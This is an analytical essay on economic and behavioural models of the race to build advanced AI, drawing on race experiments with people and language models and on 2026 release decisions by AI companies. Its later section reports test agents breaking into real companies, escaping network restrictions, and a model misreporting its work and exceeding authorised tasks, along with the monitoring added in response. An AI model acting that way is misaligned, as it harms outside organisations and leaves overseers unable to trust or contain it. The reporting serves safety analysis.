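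Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A government that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the loss from nuclear war counts only against attacking, and a larger loss makes attacking less attractive.

The cancellation depends on assuming that both players are risk-neutral, suffer the same loss and have equally safe systems, and that the follower gets little or nothing. The most important assumption is that if one player waits, the other will still deploy. If the other might also hold back, waiting would offer some protection, and a larger potential loss would strengthen the case for it. In the example with a loss of 1 million, a one-in-2,000 chance that the rival would also hold back is enough to make waiting the better choice. With a loss of 1,000, that chance would have to be above 35%.

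A larger possible loss, however, gives a developer more reason to race if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has 89%, leading has an extra benefit of 10 when the loss is 1,000 and of 10,000 when the loss is 1 million. The developers who most fear a disaster may therefore race the hardest. Both rivals can believe their own system is safer, and overconfidence would make this more likely.

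Tan proposes to restore deterrence by making the leader bear a loss that the follower does not. A developer would deposit money in advance and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the example, a private loss of 500 in the event of disaster would raise the value at which leading becomes worthwhile from 11 to 67, so a developer with a system worth 50 would wait. With a private loss of only 100, the threshold would be 22 and the same developer would deploy. Full correction requires a private loss of twice D, and Tan concedes that nobody could deposit that much for a global catastrophe.

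If limited liability means the company can lose at most 200 in a disaster, the expected payoff from leading is +15 instead of −65. What Tan describes as suicide is then an ordinary profitable risk for the shareholders, and other people bear most of the possible loss.

### When a shared loss does make restraint stable

In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, a large enough shared loss can make restraint stable. Two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both also lose c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of still being first. Mutual restraint is stable when

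c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%, the right-hand side is 24. The table shows a country's expected payoff when the shared loss is below 24 and when it is above 24.

| What the two countries do | Shared loss of 10 | Shared loss of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates and its rival does not | 74 | 44 |
| Its rival accelerates and it does not | 26 | −4 |
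| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

When the loss is 10, each country gains by accelerating whatever the other does, but if both accelerate, both end up worse off than if neither had. When the loss is 40, each country does better to match what it expects its rival to do, whether that is restraint or acceleration, so a race remains possible. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise ways for each side to verify what the other is doing.

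The RAND model matches Tan's argument when the rival is already accelerating. Joining in then gains a country 24 in both columns, so the shared loss cancels out. The shared loss matters in the RAND model only because a country can be the one that starts the race. Tan similarly attributes the difference to whether the decision comes before or during the race. In practice, whether the shared loss matters therefore depends on whether developers believe that their rivals could still be persuaded to hold back.

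### Does the number of firms matter?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that a race with more firms is more dangerous. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is spread among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that this happens because a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

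Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development in this model, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses when the number of firms passes the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. Restricting computing power might therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market but increase it when there are few firms.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches a different result. In its model, the firm with the loosest restrictions determines the chance of catastrophe for everyone, and the risk is highest with two competitors. When there are many firms, a small relaxation of safety is less likely to change who wins, so each firm has less reason to try it. By Polborn's formula, two is the most dangerous number only if the prize for winning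 is worth less than the loss from a catastrophe. Economists who all assume rational firms can therefore disagree about whether another competitor adds danger, because they make different assumptions about the prize and about how one firm's recklessness affects the total risk.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models such a race among three laboratories. A catastrophe destroys the stakes of all three, but each counts only its own when it decides how fast to go. When they race, they get through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

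The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of competition at whatever value made the laboratories choose the assumed speed, so the model cannot show that competition explains how fast real companies move. It does help show what a policy would have to change. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race because each laboratory gains as much from going faster as it did before. Even the common rule leaves out harm to anyone other than the laboratories.

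### A lagging firm that follows prospect theory

Replacing the rational firm with one that follows prospect theory can reverse a release decision. Suppose a firm has fallen behind and will lose 100 units of value if it withholds its new system. If it releases the system, it has a 50% chance of catching up and losing nothing, and a 50% chance of losing 200 units. Its managers use the firm's position before it fell behind as their reference point. Under the 1992 formulas, withholding has a value of −130 and releasing has a value of −108, so the firm releases the system.

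If the release also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that loses the firm 1,000,000, the value of releasing falls to −139 and the firm holds back. The disaster lowers the average result by only 1 unit, but it lowers the value by 31 because the firm overweights small probabilities. A risk-neutral firm would also hold back, since releasing is worse by 1 unit on average. If withholding lost 105 instead of 100, the risk-neutral firm would release the system, but the firm that follows the 1992 formulas still would not.

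The table shows how easily the prediction changes.

| Assumption | Value of withholding | Value of releasing | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster is possible | −130 | −108 | Release |
| One-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000 | −130 | −139 | Withhold |
| Same disaster, but managers treat the chance as zero | −130 | −108 | Release |
| Same disaster, but the firm can lose at most 1,000 | −130 | −108 | Release |
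| Same disaster, with an exponent of 0.71 instead of 0.88 | −59 | −47 | Release |
| No disaster is possible, and managers already accept being 100 behind | 0 | −35 | Withhold |

Limited liability has the same effect here as ignoring the danger. The firm waits only if it would itself lose at least about 650,000 in a disaster, 6,500 times what it loses by waiting. Managers could take the risk of disaster very seriously and still release the system because most of the harm would fall on others. An observer who saw only the release could not tell whether the managers had ignored the probability of disaster or other people's losses.

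The exponent of 0.71 is the average Imai and colleagues found for losses, so even a well-supported change to one parameter reverses the prediction. Other weighting functions that fit ordinary choices about equally well would give the same disaster much more weight or almost none.

### Which conclusions survive?

Tan's cancellation still holds under most changes to how firms perceive risk. Leading and following carry the same chance of the same disaster, so a firm that exaggerates or ignores that chance does so for both options. In the example with a system worth 50, a firm following the 1992 formulas would still deploy, whether the shared loss was 1,000 or 1 million. Managers who would feel much worse about causing a disaster than suffering one might hold back, because their guilt has the same effect as Tan's private liability.

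Random errors could also weaken the result. In logit choice with a fixed sensitivity to payoffs, the advantage of 35 from leading has the same effect however large the disaster is. But if people judge differences relative to the total at stake, 35 is negligible next to an expected loss of 100,000, and each player would hold back about half the time. A bigger disaster would then reduce deployment by making the players almost indifferent rather than more careful.

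The general RAND result also holds, since a larger shared loss still favours restraint if leaders take it into account. The threshold at which restraint becomes stable is less reliable. Leaders who dismiss an unlikely catastrophe will behave as if c were zero, and each will again gain by accelerating. If they exaggerate its probability, restraint could become stable even when the true expected loss is well below the threshold. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and benefits alike, but acknowledge that real countries may not.

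The point at which firms stop in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends heavily on how they weigh small probabilities. Suppose another step adds 0.5% to a firm's value and has a 0.1% chance of destroying it. A rational firm continues. A firm that follows Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas treats the 0.1% chance as about 0.8% and weighs losses more heavily than gains, so it stops. A firm that ignores any chance below 1% would keep taking steps like this one, even after the expected loss exceeded the gain. The prediction that greater danger shortens the race therefore holds only if firms notice the increase.

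Polborn's model gives another reason not to rely on the psychology of an average firm. In it, companies that value winning differently all end up with the same restrictions, and the most reckless company determines how loose they are. If each firm independently had a one-in-ten probability of ignoring very small chances of disaster, a group of five would have about a 41% chance of including at least one such firm.

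## What do people and language models do in experimental AI races?

Experimenters can test race models by having people play a simple version of the race for money. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) did this with pairs of online volunteers. Each volunteer played a company developing a technology, and in every round both companies simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development.

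### A race for a £2 prize

A safe choice moved a company forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. Players earned 1 point each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races should average nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

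Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen unsafe in every round faced the maximum, and one who had done so in half the rounds faced half of it. Losers kept their small earnings from each round, however often they had chosen unsafe.

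The table shows the average earnings, in points, of players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Always safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher risk levels, two careful players earn far more than two reckless ones, but a player who stays careful against a reckless rival earns almost nothing.

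### The planned predictions failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices. To measure those attitudes, they first asked each participant to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a sure 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70 points.

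Neither prediction held. The main analysis covers 338 participants and their 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. Participants chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played. Jaspersen and colleagues got a similar result when they tried to predict insurance purchases from lottery choices.

Prospect theory does not easily explain why the higher risk made no difference. A winner who chose unsafe 56% of the time faced a setback risk of about 34% in one group and 50% in the other. The theory's 1992 weighting formula converts these risks into decision weights of about 0.35 and 0.45, which are closer together but still different.

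Members of the group with a maximum risk of 10% chose unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than members of the other two groups. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group months later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the group with a maximum risk of 60%. The differences between the groups were not significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

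### The rival's last move and the gap between players

After the planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Patterns found this way are more likely than results predicted in advance to be due to chance.

People tended to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, and this was the clearest pattern. The coefficient was 0.640 in the full regression without the player's first-round choice and 0.607 in the one with it, and both were significant. A coefficient of 0.607 means that a player who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time does so about 65% of the time after an unsafe move by the rival. But in the type of regression planned in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the coefficient was only 0.282 and just missed significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent response to the rival may therefore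 be due to some pairs being more reckless than others.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient for being one step further ahead was −0.238 in the first full regression (not significant, p = 0.113) and −0.296 in the second (barely significant, p = 0.048). The second coefficient implies that being one step behind raises a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to 57%.

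The two coefficients apply only when both players have just chosen safe. If a player has just chosen unsafe and the rival safe, the second regression implies a coefficient of about +0.17, so being ahead goes with slightly more unsafe play. A simpler regression that assumed the same effect in every situation also gave a positive coefficient (0.106), but it was not significant at the 5% level. These results give only limited support to the idea, from research on firms performing below their targets, that people take risks to catch up.

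No participant developed the technology alone, so the experiment does not measure how much competition increased unsafe play. The regressions also explain little of the variation in choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han reproduced the broad pattern with a model in which players copy strategies that earn more, with a probability given by a logit formula. With a sensitivity to earnings of 2, almost everyone plays unsafe at a maximum risk of 10% and almost nobody does at 90%. A sensitivity of 0.01 fits the data best. At that level, a player who sees another strategy earning 50 points more copies it with a probability of about 62%, not much above the 50% expected if earnings had no effect.

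### A private setback is not a shared catastrophe

The experiment tests how people compete when recklessness may hurt the winner. In most race models, a catastrophe also ruins the loser, which can reverse the best response to a reckless rival.

Suppose the setback is private, the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses unsafe. A player who starts with one safe move and then matches the rival finishes half a step behind, avoids the setback and keeps about 17 points on average. Matching the rival from the first round leads to a tie and an average of only 7 points. If the setback is shared, so that a single draw decides whether both players lose everything, keeping up becomes the better choice, because it still earns an average of 7 points while staying half a step behind earns less than 2.

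The most a player could lose was also only a few pounds, and the risks were far from rare, so the experiment cannot show whether people neglect or exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger. A version in which the setback ruined both players would be closer to the theoretical models, although the stakes would still be small.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) compares the human participants with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that played the same game. Several of the models were small, cheap versions rather than the companies' strongest.

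Pham and colleagues also trained a separate algorithm to predict each group's choices from the state of the race. The table lists the information that contributed most to those predictions for the people and for six of the models.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
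| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No strong predictor |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option almost exactly as often as people did, but the predictions suggest it did so for different reasons. The rival's last move contributed 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival much as people did, but chose the unsafe option less than half as often as they did.

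Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. This pattern is extreme but sensible, because at a maximum risk of 10%, always choosing unsafe earns more than always choosing safe, whatever the rival does, while at 90%, two players who choose safe do far better than two who choose unsafe. People behaved almost the same at 60% and 90%, so a model that responds sensibly to the risk would predict their behaviour badly.

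Individual language models also varied less than people. Pham and colleagues grouped the first five rounds of play into 11 common patterns. People's play included all 11, while Claude Opus 5's 60 sequences fell into two. Some of this difference is expected, because the human data came from 340 people, whereas each model played repeatedly against copies of itself. Together, the seven models ranged from mostly safe to mostly unsafe play.

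Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 83% and 87% of the time. Economists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. These results cannot settle that disagreement because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

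A language model can make plausible choices in a game without working out their consequences. Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven, could follow the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. The seven models may do better, but they were not given this test. A low rate of unsafe choices might therefore reflect a reaction to the word "unsafe" rather than a judgment about risk.

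### How the wording changes a model's choices

Earlier work had found that a model's attitude to risk can depend on the scenario around a choice. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five language models choices between a sure half point, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, which all have the same expected value. Some versions described a chance to gain and others a need to prevent a loss. Prospect theory predicts more gambling in the loss versions.

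When the models played a sports coach, they picked the riskiest tactic 86% of the time when their team was 15 points behind and less than 1% of the time when the score was level. This seems to fit prospect theory's prediction very closely, but it is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because the two versions differ in more than wording. A coach who is far behind near the end has good reason to gamble, since a small improvement will not win the game.

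The pattern reversed when the models made a career choice. They took the safe job 87% of the time when they faced decline and 42% of the time when they could advance. In the scenario closest to a release decision, the models played the chief executive of a technology company considering a merger. They accepted the safe terms 66% of the time when the company was losing market share and 62% of the time when it could gain some. They did not choose the riskiest option in any of the 250 answers.

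The models' choices also varied with the language of the question. In a border dispute written in English, no model chose the most aggressive military option when its country was losing territory, but the models chose it 6% of the time when the same dispute was written in French.

When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical notation, the two models tested almost always judged the options equal. In one answer that Payne quotes, the model treated value as proportional to points, which makes the options equal. The result shows that the models could do the calculation, but it doesn't show how they would behave in a real decision described without emotive words.

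The models Payne tested are now old, and newer ones depend less on wording, at least in simple gambles. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) worded a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing in 68 ways. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 valued the gamble almost identically in most versions, while Claude Opus 5 was noticeably less stable. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models more often calculate the expected value, which does not depend on the wording.

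Newer models' choices can still change with the stakes. Claude Sonnet 5 valued small gambles about 10% below their average payoff, but the discount grew to 24% when the average was $10 million. It would accept about $7.6 million for certain instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Three other leading models also became more cautious as the sums grew, as Holt and Laury's participants did with real money. The models' money was hypothetical, so they may be repeating a pattern found in human writing.

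Mikaelson and colleagues also tested scenarios in which a bad result had a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. The models were cautious in these scenarios, even when the wording changed. They may treat the threshold for such a consequence as one they must never cross. If so, a model could refuse when a researcher's instructions mention a catastrophe, almost regardless of its probability. The tests used only even odds, so they do not show how a model would respond to a one-in-a-million chance.

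### Can language models stand in for executives?

Experimenters can rarely recruit the heads of AI companies, but they can have a language model play an executive thousands of times at little expense. The results depend heavily on which model they choose, however. In the race experiment, a researcher using one model would estimate that companies cut safety 17% of the time, while a researcher using another would estimate 83%. The experiment provides no evidence that real executives behave at either rate.

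Telling the model what kind of executive to play does not solve the problem. When Pham and colleagues changed the instruction from the most cautious personality to the most risk-seeking, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. That share differed by only about five points between people who had picked the safest gambles and people who had picked the riskiest. A researcher who describes an executive as bold will probably see bold choices, but these mostly reflect the researcher's own assumption.

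Repeated runs can also give false confidence. Suppose one executive in 20 would take a gamble that the others refuse. If a model refused it in all 1,000 runs, a researcher who treated those runs as 1,000 executives would conclude that practically nobody takes the gamble. Using several models would add variety, but the mix of models would not match the mix of people who run companies.

Training a model on human choices, as with Centaur, may help it imitate ordinary participants. But even a perfect imitation of the people in the race experiment would only show how online volunteers play for £2. Researchers have no comparable record of executives facing catastrophic decisions, so they could neither train a model on such decisions nor check its predictions about them.

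Language models are more useful for preparing experiments. Before paying people to take part, a researcher can use them to find ambiguous instructions or to see whether a small change in the payoffs makes one strategy much more profitable. The models' choices are also direct evidence about the models themselves, which matters if a company lets one make decisions for it. The tests should then use the same model and instructions as the company, because a different version could behave quite differently.

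## Can the release decisions AI companies have made test these models?

AI companies have restricted, delayed or withheld several powerful models, most of them in 2026, and have usually given a reason. The executives who made these decisions had billions of dollars at stake, whereas the volunteers in the race experiment competed for £2. The executives' decisions could therefore test the behavioural models better than the experiment did, if outsiders can find out what the executives knew, what else they could have done and what they stood to lose.

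### Models that companies held back

The practice goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but published only a small version. OpenAI said it feared people would use the full model to produce spam and false news. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had published a replica, so OpenAI had little to gain from waiting longer.

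Anthropic gave up more by holding back Claude Mythos. In April 2026 it offered an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners, citing the model's skill at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, reports that he thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

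OpenAI faced a similar problem that August with its model Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

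On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said it would release the model soon. It could have withheld Astra or released it without special limits. It chose to offer the model widely but restrict the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, because it believed its safeguards made severe harm sufficiently unlikely. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one request in 12 still succeeded.

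OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Some investors were disappointed with its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anthropic had reported more than $11.5 billion for the same period.

Four weeks after confirming Astra's rating, OpenAI shelved an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reported that the new model wrote better and handled complex tasks with less help. But in internal tests it sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that safety involved a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (also quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen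 GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI planned to reuse the underlying model, so it lost time but not all of its investment.

Anthropic's next delay came at an earlier stage of a model's development. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. He said the company needed the time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment with human intentions and values. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

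Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But smaller research projects continued and recovered some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic had released updated versions of its two most powerful models three weeks before the announcement.

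### Rules that make caution depend on rivals

Some companies' safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The newsletter Transformer covered the change under the title *The end of voluntary pauses*.

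If every company adopted such a rule, it could require at most one of them to pause, because only one can be well ahead of all the others. It would not require any company to pause when the leading companies are level, which is also when the pressure to cut back on safety is likely to be strongest.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time.

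The condition about overall risk has the same logic as Tan's argument about shared catastrophes. If a rival's reckless release has already made a disaster likely, a second release may add little to the total risk, and the clause then permits it. Each company can reason this way about the other.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a broader condition, under which the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. A competitor that was merely catching up could free Anthropic from a duty to pause, while OpenAI would have to wait for an unsafe release. OpenAI's clause may not last, because the company was already rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

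Conditional rules also require companies to know where their rivals stand. OpenAI has started to publish a measure of its progress in pretraining, partly to help the industry agree on common limits. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. A company might accept that disadvantage because it cares about safety, or because it expects common limits to slow its rivals too.

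These rules make release decisions harder to interpret. If a company releases a dangerous model after a rival catches up, its managers may be gambling to regain their lead, calculating that holding back would protect nobody, or following the policy. Anthropic's delay in November seems more cautious than its policy required, since Amodei described the gap between American companies as only a few months. But Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a significant lead, so this is uncertain.

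### Test agents that reached real systems

In 2026, several companies discovered that AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own, had broken into real computer systems during tests or training. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main cases.

| Company | When it became public | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw |
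| Anthropic | 30 July | A review of 141,000 test runs found that Claude had broken into three organisations |
| Meta | 5 August | A Muse model reached the internet through a faulty test set-up and broke into another company |
| Google | 18 September | Gemini had broken into three companies in May, in part by guessing a password |

All these intrusions did some harm, so they were failures of containment. They were near misses only relative to something much worse, such as an agent damaging a hospital or a power grid. Nobody knows how often such an intrusion would lead to a disaster, so it is unclear how near these came.

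Anthropic's review also shows how easily a company can overlook such events. If each of the three break-ins happened in a separate run, about one run in 47,000 involved a break-in. A check of 1,000 randomly chosen runs would then have had about a 98% chance of missing all three.

OpenAI changed its conduct considerably after the Hugging Face attack, which it learned of a week after it occurred, Fortune (2026) reported. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, isolated its test environments and introduced monitoring meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August.

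On 20 September an agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it now trained its frontier models without live internet access and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

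Anthropic paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). It also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and let each team return only after it met set security criteria, Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Axios added that neither company was stopping.

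These changes resemble the behaviour of people in Tinsley and colleagues' experiments who saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened. But the AI companies also faced bad publicity, angry lawmakers and possible lawsuits, which the participants did not. Google's case could help separate the two influences. Gemini broke into the three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. If Google knew of the break-ins and tightened its testing before the newspaper asked, it learned from the events themselves. If it tightened its testing only afterwards, publicity is the better explanation.

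### What each model would predict

Expected utility, prospect theory and learning from experience can each explain most of the decisions, but only with assumptions that outsiders cannot check.

| Decision | Expected utility | Prospect theory | Learning from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 released in stages | Fits if early use would reveal misuse | Fits if OpenAI overweighted a small risk | Explains the full release better than the initial fear |
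| Mythos held back for months | Fits if the expected harm to Anthropic exceeded the value of its lead | Fits if Anthropic overweighted the risk, or felt secure in its lead | Weak fit, because the delay came before the summer's incidents |
| GPT-6 Astra released with limits | Fits if the limits removed most of the risk and little of the revenue | Fits if OpenAI saw itself as behind and accepted more risk | Fits, because new safeguards followed the Hugging Face attack |
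| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Fits if waiting was cheap | Fits only with some reference points | Fits, because it followed a summer of incidents |
| Anthropic's pretraining delayed | Fits if better security was worth six weeks | Fits if Anthropic overweighted the risk of theft or misalignment | Partial fit, because Anthropic denied that an incident prompted it |

Judgements of OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra depend heavily on the assumptions. Suppose waiting would cost OpenAI $2 billion and a serious incident after release would cost it $40 billion. A risk-neutral company would wait if release made such an incident more than 5% likely. Waiting would look overcautious to an observer who put the chance at 2% and sensible to one who put it at 10%.

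OpenAI also had selfish reasons to wait. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra and could reuse the new model's base, so delaying the new model lost it less than cancelling a first product would have. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general was suing the company, so a new incident would have been especially damaging. The decision therefore does not show that OpenAI weighed harm to other people heavily.

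Prospect theory's prediction again depends on the reference point. If OpenAI's managers compared the outcomes with the planned launch, waiting was a sure loss, and they might have gambled on releasing the model. If they compared them with the company's existing position, waiting was no loss, and loss aversion would have favoured it.

OpenAI's weaker revenue might suggest that its managers felt behind and were ready to gamble. Shelving the model counts against this application of prospect theory, but not against the theory as a whole, because the managers may have cared more about keeping their customers' trust than about catching up with Anthropic. Only records from before the decision could show which comparison they were making.

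Amodei's account of risk fits neither expected utility nor prospect theory well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change that chance by being careful. The managers in March and Shapira's review drew the same distinction between gambling and taking a risk they could control. A formula that turns a given probability into a weight leaves out an executive's belief that effort will reduce the probability. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this control more than he argues for it. If Amodei is overconfident, the error is in his estimate of the probability, and no weighting function would correct it.

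Logit choice is even harder to test on single decisions, because it is compatible with either choice. To count errors, an observer would need to know which option was better for the company, and nobody knows this for GPT-6.1 Astra. An observer could use many similar decisions to check whether more serious errors are rarer, but companies make few decisions of this kind and the stakes differ each time.

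Models of learning from experience make a more distinctive prediction, that caution should rise after an incident and fade as safe months pass. OpenAI's conduct from July to September partly fits. It paused training after the Hugging Face attack, resumed its largest run in late August and stopped again after the incident on 20 September. But OpenAI said it had resumed because it had put new protections in place, and the timing of the restart can't establish whether that was the reason or its fear had faded.

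Anthropic's behaviour fits this pattern less well. Its delay in November came four months after it disclosed the break-ins, when its caution might have been fading. Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), had given the sudden speed of AI progress since the summer as one reason to slow down. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. A rational company that saw the danger growing would become more cautious even if nothing new had gone wrong.

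OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, without waiting for users to report harm. That looks more like a decision from description than one from experience. But OpenAI bases some of its tests on past incidents, which blurs the distinction. One test used hard tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of trials without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Experience can therefore affect a release decision through the choice of tests, even if the managers who read the results have forgotten the incident.

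### Can outsiders trust the stated reasons?

A company's public explanation is often the only evidence of its motives, and it can be unreliable. For example, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's stock-market prospectus of 26 October listed the delay, of more than a month, among the risks to investors and gave its purpose as preventing theft of the model. Five weeks later, after the company had raised $81 billion by selling shares, Amodei presented the delay as part of a campaign for slower AI development and gave alignment as a further reason.

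Both explanations may be true. According to the blog post, however, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so the delay is probably real, but the motive is harder to establish. Readers of OpenAI's August announcement similarly asked whether laboratories might cite safety to explain training runs that had gone badly.

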